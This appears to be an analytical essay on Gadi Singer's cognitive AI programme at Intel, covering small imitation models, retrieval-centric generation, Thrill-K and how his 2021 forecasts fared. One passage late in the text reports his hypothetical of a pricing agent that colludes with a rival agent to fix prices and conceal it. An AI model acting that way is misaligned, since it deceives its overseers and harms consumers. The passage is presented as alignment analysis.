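Singer's evidence about thinking came mainly from two models with 13 billion parameters. One was Vicuna, which university researchers made for around $300 by training Meta's LLaMA further on about 70,000 conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT. They tested it on 80 questions, with GPT-4 marking the answers, and it scored 638 points to ChatGPT's 693, or 92%. Singer repeated the developers' claim of more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality and said that GPT-4 was the judge, but he left out their description of the test as "fun and non-scientific". LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), the announcement of the model,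 also lists reasoning and mathematics as weaknesses, so Vicuna is weak evidence about thinking.

Two months before Singer's essay, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) had examined this way of building models in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's outputs. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of these models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But tests of factual knowledge, coding and general problem-solving showed little or no improvement over the original models, and sometimes a decline. The imitation models had learned ChatGPT's confident tone and orderly layout. One of them answered a question about a reinforcement learning method neatly and authoritatively, but the answer was wrong throughout.

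Starting from a larger base model helped much more than adding imitation data, which counts against the idea that a small model can acquire a large one's general ability by imitating it. A narrower experiment gave Singer's case more support. When Gudibande and colleagues trained a model only on ChatGPT's answers to questions resembling those in one factual test, its score on that test rose sharply and came close to ChatGPT's. Singer was recommending targeted models of roughly this kind, though he didn't cite the paper.

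Orca, from Microsoft Research, was stronger evidence. It learned from GPT-4's step-by-step explanations as well as its answers. By the figures Singer reported, it scored more than twice as high as Vicuna on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and equalled ChatGPT. Microsoft had not yet released the model, so outsiders could not try it on other tasks. The result suggests that a small model can use reasoning methods it learned with a large model's help. Training Orca still required GPT-4, so the savings came only from running a smaller model.

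### From added retrieval to retrieval at the centre

In late 2023, Singer proposed changing the small model's role in *Knowledge Retrieval Takes Center Stage*. In ordinary RAG, retrieved text supplements the model's own memory. In retrieval-centric generation (RCG), nearly all the information comes from outside the model, most of it absent from the training data, and the model mainly interprets it. Singer compared this to the difference between constants and variables in a program. For example, a large model's training data already covers the Ford Mustang, but a model used by a manufacturer for work on an unreleased car must handle names and figures that weren't in its training data.

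Singer's simplest business example concerned suppliers. If one document lists B as a supplier of A, and another lists C as a supplier of B, the model should conclude that C is a second-tier supplier of A. Because the documents provide the names, the model can do this even for companies founded last week, provided it has the general pattern, which Singer called a schema.

The term RCG came from Kioxia, a Japanese memory chip maker. In *SimplyRetrieve* (2023), Ng, Miyashita and colleagues compared RCG with RAG using the same 13-billion-parameter model and the same company documents, changing only the instruction. For RCG they told the model to answer "with the provided knowledge", and for RAG they told it that it "may use the provided knowledge". They asked where Kioxia's factory was. Under the RCG instruction the model correctly named two sites in Japan, Yokkaichi and Kitakami. Under the RAG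 instruction it mentioned Yokkaichi but added factories in Thailand, Malaysia, China and the United States.

Singer presented this as one example and noted that RAG might do better on others. The paper's only numerical comparison used just ten questions, which a language model had written from the documents. RCG scored 0.413 and RAG 0.359 on a measure of how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer. But RCG's score varied between 0.306 and 0.414 depending on how much of the retrieved text the researchers gave the model, from half to all of it. The difference between RCG and RAG is smaller than that range, so it may well be noise.

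Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, later tested a similar change of wording on a larger set of 200 questions, giving a 3-billion-parameter model retrieved passages for them. The model got 12.0% right when told to answer from the passages, 12.5% when told to use them only if they helped, and 19.5% without any passages. An instruction is evidently not enough to make a small model a good interpreter. Singer had anticipated something like this when he wrote that RCG might need different training, but neither he nor Kioxia tested such training.

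### Schemas in the network or in a graph

Singer's 2021 design would have handled the supplier example with a knowledge base. A program would store the links between companies, apply a rule and show the steps. In the RCG post, he assigned that work to the network. He specified networks that "learn and abstract the schema as an emergent capability", rather than systems that consult an explicit schema in a knowledge graph.

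This can be read as a retreat from explicit symbols. Deep learning had produced abilities that Singer once doubted it could reach alone, and he now wrote that models already showed a fair grasp of schemas. The systems in both essays keep information in weights and in searchable documents, which puts them in Class 2 of his 2021 classification. They don't use the structured middle tier of Thrill-K.

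Another possibility is that Singer was only limiting the scope of one article. He prefaced the remark with "in this discussion", and he never wrote in the article that knowledge graphs were a mistake. He had promoted Thrill-K in the spring, and as early as 2021 he had acknowledged that the knowledge he wanted might take various forms.

The wording favours the narrower reading, but the proposed system did change, whatever Singer intended. A schema in the weights is as hard to inspect as any other learned pattern. A reader can check in the retrieved documents that B supplies A and C supplies B, but not whether the model applied the right rule when it combined them. In 2021 Singer had wanted people to be able to inspect that step too.

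Singer's own example of a learned schema is closer to his original proposal than to the version he was using it to illustrate. He cited Hypotheses-to-Theories, a method that used GPT-4 to find rules about family relationships. As Zhu and colleagues explain in *Large Language Models can Learn Rules* (2023), the model first proposes rules while answering practice questions. The method checks these rules against the known answers and saves the good ones as text in a library, from which the model then has to retrieve rules to answer new questions. Before Zhu and colleagues added the library, incorrect rules accounted for 65% of the model's errors on the family problems. A network discovered the schemas, but the method stored them outside the network, where anyone can read or correct them.

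### Intel's interest in small models

Nimble models suited Intel commercially. Singer wrote that giant models needed massive installations of accelerators such as GPUs, the chips on which Nvidia had built its lead, while a small model could run on a single ordinary processor. He named three Intel product lines that ran the smaller versions of Meta's Llama 2 well. In an interview with Fierce Electronics that autumn, he recommended running small, retrieval-based models on an "AI PC", a category Intel was promoting with its new Core Ultra chip. He also said customers would need both the cloud and local machines.

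Kioxia sells the storage in which an RCG system would keep its documents. Both companies therefore have a reason to prefer savings from smaller models over savings from running large ones more efficiently in someone else's data centre. The technical claims could still be true, and a hospital has good reasons to keep patient records on its own machines.

### Small models and retrieval since 2023

Retrieval itself has continued to work well. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Hagen, Mothe and colleagues reported on a September 2025 seminar of 39 researchers. They described retrieval as effective for tying a model's statements to documents, but listed evaluation and the handling of uncertainty among the open problems. One participant, Qingyao Ai, presented a technique that takes the opposite approach to RCG. It converts retrieved documents into parameters and adds them to the network, because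 long passages in the prompt require a lot of computation and can make complex reasoning worse.

The evidence on small models is less favourable. In the main part of the 2026 study, Pandey tested four models of 360 million to 7 billion parameters on questions for which a passage containing the answer was available. The 7-billion-parameter model correctly answered only 14.6% of the questions it had previously missed, and it missed 41.6% of those it had previously got right. Because it had answered few questions correctly before, its score still rose by about 4 percentage points. With passages from an ordinary search, its score fell by about 3 points.

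These figures probably make small models look worse than they are. Pandey counted a passage as suitable if it contained the answer's wording, even if it didn't answer the question, and required the model's answer to match the reference exactly. Counting answers that were correct but wordy or partly matching would raise the 14.6% to about 21%. PopQA accepted any response that contained the right answer, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies. Pandey also used older, compressed models with no special training in retrieval. Even so, a 7-billion-parameter model that fails to use most of the relevant text is a problem for a design that relies on the model mainly to interpret text. Larger models also did better in the multiple-choice results of Singh and colleagues.

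Small models have nevertheless become more capable and more common. Communications of the ACM's *The Big Shrink in LLMs* describes Microsoft's 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3.5-mini, which runs on a phone, and Nvidia's Minitron family, which researchers made by cutting down a larger model and retraining it on less than 3% of the original data. Google likewise trained Gemini 1.5 Flash to imitate the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. Singer had expected giant models to be used this way, as teachers for smaller ones.

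However, a cheap model is not necessarily a small one. Even the part of DeepSeek-V3 that runs for each token is more than twice Singer's size limit for a nimble model. Retrieval also adds expense and delay. When Mallen and colleagues added a retrieved paragraph to each PopQA question, GPT-3's price rose from $0.46 to $3.08 per thousand questions, and the response time of a 6-billion-parameter model almost doubled. A small model can still be cheaper even with the extra text, but a buyer would have to compare the cost per correct answer, which neither the parameter count nor the price per token gives.

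## How the agenda was received and how its forecasts fared, 2022 to 2026

Little discussion of Singer's programme has been published outside Intel. Singer and colleagues published the Thrill-K paper through AGI 2022, a small conference on artificial general intelligence where hybrid designs were already familiar. Researchers in neuro-symbolic AI and AI safety appear not to have replied to it at length. The business press gave Singer some attention. In April 2022, for example, he discussed cognitive AI and the limits of existing systems in *Gadi Singer* (2022), an episode of Technovation, a podcast for technology executives.

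View counts on Intel's website give a rough idea of Singer's readership. His January 2021 post on deep knowledge had 2,668 views by January 2026, and his other posts from 2020 and 2021 also had a few thousand. His 2023 post on small models had about 12,800. These counts are from different dates and leave out readers on Medium, where he also published. The 2023 post's practical subject may have attracted readers, since Bair's *Intel Labs Introduces RAG-FiT Open-Source Framework for Retrieval Augmented Generation in LLMs*, a post about a retrieval tool, had 10,900 views. ChatGPT had also brought many more people to the subject by then.

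Other people carried on the wider argument about symbols. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus disputed the view that "scaling is all you need" and pointed out that large models still had trouble with reliable symbolic reasoning. Scientific American reported that IBM was backing neuro-symbolic methods as a path to general intelligence, while Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called them "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn. Sutton still held the view he had set out in *The Bitter Lesson*, and said that adding a more hand-crafted, symbolic element was "probably a mistake". Thrill-K played only a small part in this debate, probably because it came without a program or a test result that other researchers could reproduce or improve on.

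### What the group built

Most of what the group released either improved neural networks or made them easier to use. Intel's further reading on cognitive AI includes KD-VLP, a model that connects images with text. During training, KD-VLP learns to predict labels supplied by a separate network that finds and names objects in pictures. It then works without that network because its own weights hold what it learned. The "Object Knowledge Distillation" named in its full title therefore stores knowledge in parametric memory, which Singer wanted AI to depend on less.

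Vasudev Lal, who co-wrote the Thrill-K paper, worked on two later models that also had no separate knowledge base. BridgeTower adds connections from the networks that process images and text to the layers that combine them. LDM3D turns a written prompt into a 360-degree image with depth. Both appear in Bair's *Intel Labs’ Top Stories of 2023*, a list of ten achievements that mentions neither Thrill-K nor cognitive AI. A promotional list is weak evidence about a research programme, but a working Thrill-K system would have been an obvious candidate for it.

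The closest released software was fastRAG, a toolkit for building RAG systems. NLP Summit's *Intel’s fastRAG for Medical Use-cases* lists its presenter, Moshe Wasserblat, as a member of Intel Labs' Emergent AI group, which Singer directed. Wasserblat and two colleagues later produced RAG-FiT, which prepares data, trains a model to use retrieved text and tests the result. Singer had suggested that retrieval-centric models might need such training. Both tools mainly support ordinary retrieval (Class 2 in Singer's classification) rather than reasoning over deep knowledge.

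In August 2025 Singer and at least three of his Thrill-K co-authors received a patent on a deep learning model with "tightly integrated functional nonparametric memory", according to Patent Leaderboard's *Nagib Hakim*. Nonparametric memory is information kept outside the network's weights, so the patent is close to the Thrill-K idea. However, inventors can patent an invention in the US without building it. Singer and his colleagues had called Thrill-K a proposed blueprint, and Intel does not appear to have released a working version.

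### What became of the group

Intel still had a cognitive AI team in 2024. In insideHPC's *At 2024 AI Hardware & Edge AI Summit*, Lal described its projects and its use of Intel's Gaudi chips. Greg Lavender, the technology chief whose organisation included Intel Labs, left in June 2025, as CRN's *13 Major Intel Executive Hires, Exits And Other Moves Under Lip-Bu Tan* reports. A month later Lal, who had been technical lead for cognitive AI, moved to Oracle, according to The Org's *Vasudev Lal*. Intel archived fastRAG in January 2026 and will provide no more bug fixes or updates, according to the project page, Intel Labs' *fastRAG*.

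On 2 September 2026, Globes' *Intel shuts down Israel AI lab* reported that Intel was closing the laboratory Wasserblat led and laying off its 13 employees. The team had existed for about a decade and published more than 50 papers. Its later work included research agents and reinforcement learning for mathematical reasoning. It is not clear whether the laboratory still belonged to Singer's organisation. The closure is poor evidence about the value of the laboratory's research, since Intel internally attributed the decision to geography and had been cutting about a quarter of its workforce in Israel and a similar share worldwide.

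It is unclear whether Singer is still at Intel. In January 2026 Intel's AI research page still listed him as director of the Emergent AI Research Lab, but the page is undated and may have been old. By September Intel had cut its vice presidents from about 450 to about 200. There appears to be no public announcement that Singer has left.

In his 2025 post *The Secret Inner Lives of AI Agents*, Singer turned to alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as their developers and users intend. He was particularly worried about "deep scheming", in which a system plans covert actions or misleading messages to pursue a longer-term goal. He also wrote about deep scheming for IEEE Micro, an engineering magazine, in *Emerging Technology and Engineering Challenges of Artificial Intelligence Deep Scheming* (Singer, 2026).

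In one of Singer's examples, a company tells a pricing agent to increase online profits. The agent finds that both companies earn more when it matches its main competitor's price changes. It then reaches an understanding with the competitor's agent, and the two agree to hide what they are doing. A written rule against price-fixing would not help if the agent gave it no weight, and Singer's 2021 store of values had the same weakness. In 2025 he asked for principles that the system weighs in its own reasoning, and for ways to observe its internal workings that the agent cannot manipulate. He still wanted people to be able to inspect a system's decisions, but they would now have to look inside the network.

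### The abilities forecast for 2025

In January 2021 Singer predicted that a new set of cognitive abilities would emerge by 2025: understanding of the real world, abstraction, reasoning, sensitivity to context, reasoned decisions and adaptation to completely new circumstances. He gave no test or threshold, so deciding whether the forecast came true involves some judgement.

Reasoning is the clearest success. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a language model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, explained how it had trained a similar model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model makes several attempts at a problem with a known answer, and a program checks each result. Training then makes the steps in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse attempts less likely, using the formula

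advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation

Suppose the model makes 16 attempts, and the 4 correct ones each earn a reward of 1. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are correct, none does better than the average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

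DeepSeek trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, without first giving it worked solutions to imitate. During training its accuracy on AIME, a difficult American high school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. It also learned to reconsider its first approach and to spend longer on hard problems. Singer described this development in his 2025 post and wrote that reasoning had turned language models into systems that "can strategize and plan". Planning was one of the abilities he had found missing in 2022.

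Adaptation to new circumstances is harder to judge. In 2019 Chollet, whose idea of broad generalization Singer had adopted, created a test for it called ARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet reported that o3, the successor to o1, scored 75.7% within the contest's spending limit, whereas GPT-4o had scored about 5%. OpenAI had trained o3 on some of the public practice puzzles, so the type of problem was not completely new to it. On a harder version released in 2025, o3 scored below 5%, but by that December GPT-5.2 Pro had reached about 54%.

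Singer's forecast about abilities was largely right, and it was bold for January 2021, when the best-known language model was GPT-3. He was least accurate about systems that can handle anything unforeseen, because ARC results show only that models became much better at one kind of unfamiliar puzzle.

### The route to those abilities

Singer wrote that he expected the new abilities by 2025 because of the growing focus on "symbolic-based approaches founded on overt, structured knowledge". But the large gains came from training language models to reason, and neither o1 nor R1 depended on a structured knowledge base. This approach was closer to Bengio's hope of extending deep learning, although the developers did not build in the causal preferences he had proposed.

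Two results from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians, allow a rough comparison of the routes. In July 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, which combined neural networks with formal symbolic systems, solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, enough for a silver medal. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and the systems needed up to three days for one problem. A year later a version of Google's Gemini, working in ordinary language, solved five problems within the contest's four and a half hours and scored 35 points, enough for gold. The problems were different and the second system was newer, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the symbolic systems. The Gemini result does show that a language model could reach this level without a symbolic program checking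 its proofs as it worked.

Singer's side has a better case if "hybrid" describes the whole system, including the tools around the network. Many language models now search documents, write and run programs, and send proofs to a checker. The documents hold information outside the model's weights, and the other tools follow explicit rules rather than the network's statistical guesses. DeepSeek's training also relied on a program to check answers, so a symbolic component helped produce the reasoning even when the finished model worked alone.

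Mathematics provides the best example. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. Its main library, Mathlib, contains more than 200,000 theorems and the definitions they depend on, much of it written by human volunteers. Mathlib closely resembles the knowledge base Singer wanted. If someone proves a theorem about every group, a basic structure in algebra, it immediately applies to any particular group, just as Singer's chestnut sparrow inherits the properties of birds. A reader can also trace a result back through the theorems it uses.

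AlphaProof, one of the two systems Google DeepMind entered in the 2024 Olympiad, wrote its proofs in Lean. A neural network proposed steps, and Lean accepted or rejected them. During training, DeepMind used the proofs Lean verified to improve the network, which could then attempt harder problems. AlphaProof solved three of the six Olympiad problems, including the hardest, which only five human contestants solved.

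The case supports Singer's view that explicit systems can make a network's reasoning more reliable. Lean rejects an invalid proof however confident it sounds, and it applies the same rules to unfamiliar arguments as to familiar ones. But the neural network still had to find the proof. Lean could verify that the proof followed from its definitions, but people had to check that the formal statement expressed the problem they cared about. In Thrill-K, by contrast, the knowledge base was supposed to supply much of the understanding that the network lacked.

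Mathematics also suits this arrangement unusually well, because its terms have exact definitions and a proof is either valid or not. A checker cannot settle in the same way whether a marketing plan is sensible. Counting every model that uses tools as a success for neuro-symbolic AI is also a problem. Belle and Marcus call the field a "broad church", but if it includes a language model with a calculator, Singer's prediction about the route could hardly fail. A stricter test is to remove the tools and see which abilities disappear. The 2025 Olympiad result suggests that much mathematical reasoning would remain, although research proofs would be much harder to trust.

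### "Mr. AI" and paid work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on real freelance jobs, offering a rough comparison with Singer's imaginary office worker. It uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed, including product designs, animations, architectural drawings and data analyses. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent receives the client's brief and files and has to produce the finished work. Human evaluators then judge whether a reasonable client would find it at least as good as the freelancer's. The index is the percentage of projects that pass.

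When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in October 2025, the best agent passed 2.5% of it. Many submissions were incomplete or poor, and some contained broken files. Singer's forecast for Mr. AI still looked sound three years after he made it, even though models had become far better at reasoning. However, the score is a poor guide to agents released since then.

A freelancer whose work fell short on 39 of 40 projects would soon run out of clients, but an employer can limit an AI system to the kinds of work it does well. The index also leaves out much of what Singer thought would get Mr. AI fired. Its projects come with a complete brief and do not require the agent to work in a team or keep talking to the client, so an agent could do well without learning who prefers afternoon meetings or noticing that a colleague has misunderstood the plan. A high score would be strong evidence that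 agents can carry out long, varied tasks, but it would show little about their theory of mind or ability to learn on the job.

### Learning after release

Progress on Singer's 2022 list is least clear in continual learning. In 2025 he wrote that developers did not expect current language models to "materially evolve and adapt once deployed". Most assistants get around this by saving notes about a user and retrieving them later. The notes preserve a client's preferences, but they don't change the network or necessarily make the assistant better at negotiating a meeting time. They resemble Singer's original design in that a user can read a saved note and delete it if it is wrong.

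Changing the weights is riskier because a network that trains on new material can lose older skills, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. One partial approach, test-time training, briefly adjusts a model using its current input. Singer mentioned this technique as an advance, but he also used DeepSeek-R1 as an example of a model that changes while in use, which is misleading. R1 learned its reasoning methods during training, before DeepSeek released it, and its weights stay the same when it spends longer on a user's problem.

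Singer had come to see continual learning as a safety problem as well as an ability AI systems lacked. A system that learns from managing a company's stock might behave differently on day 100 than on day one, so testing it before release would no longer be enough. This gives developers a reason to keep the weights fixed even if they solve the problem of forgetting.

### The forecast for the end of the decade

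Intel's other dated forecast still has several years to run. On its cognitive AI page, the company expected third-wave technologies such as the three levels of knowledge to develop over about ten years, as deep learning had, and to reach "material commercial use" by the end of the decade. If third-wave AI includes any language model that reasons and uses outside tools, businesses already use it. But Intel also expected the next phase to be a "new symbolic AI" with explicit, structured knowledge bases covering text, images and other kinds of data, and this design has not become the usual one.

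Some developers have moved partway towards what Intel forecast. Microsoft's GraphRAG, released as open source in 2024, uses a language model to extract people, organisations and other entities from documents and record their relationships. It then groups the entities and summarises each group to help answer questions about a whole collection. This is close to Singer's 2021 suggestion that machine learning could extend a knowledge base. However, GraphRAG uses a language model to interpret the summaries rather than a logic program to derive the answer. To fulfil Intel's forecast, products would have to reason with the structure itself, as Class 3 systems were supposed to do.
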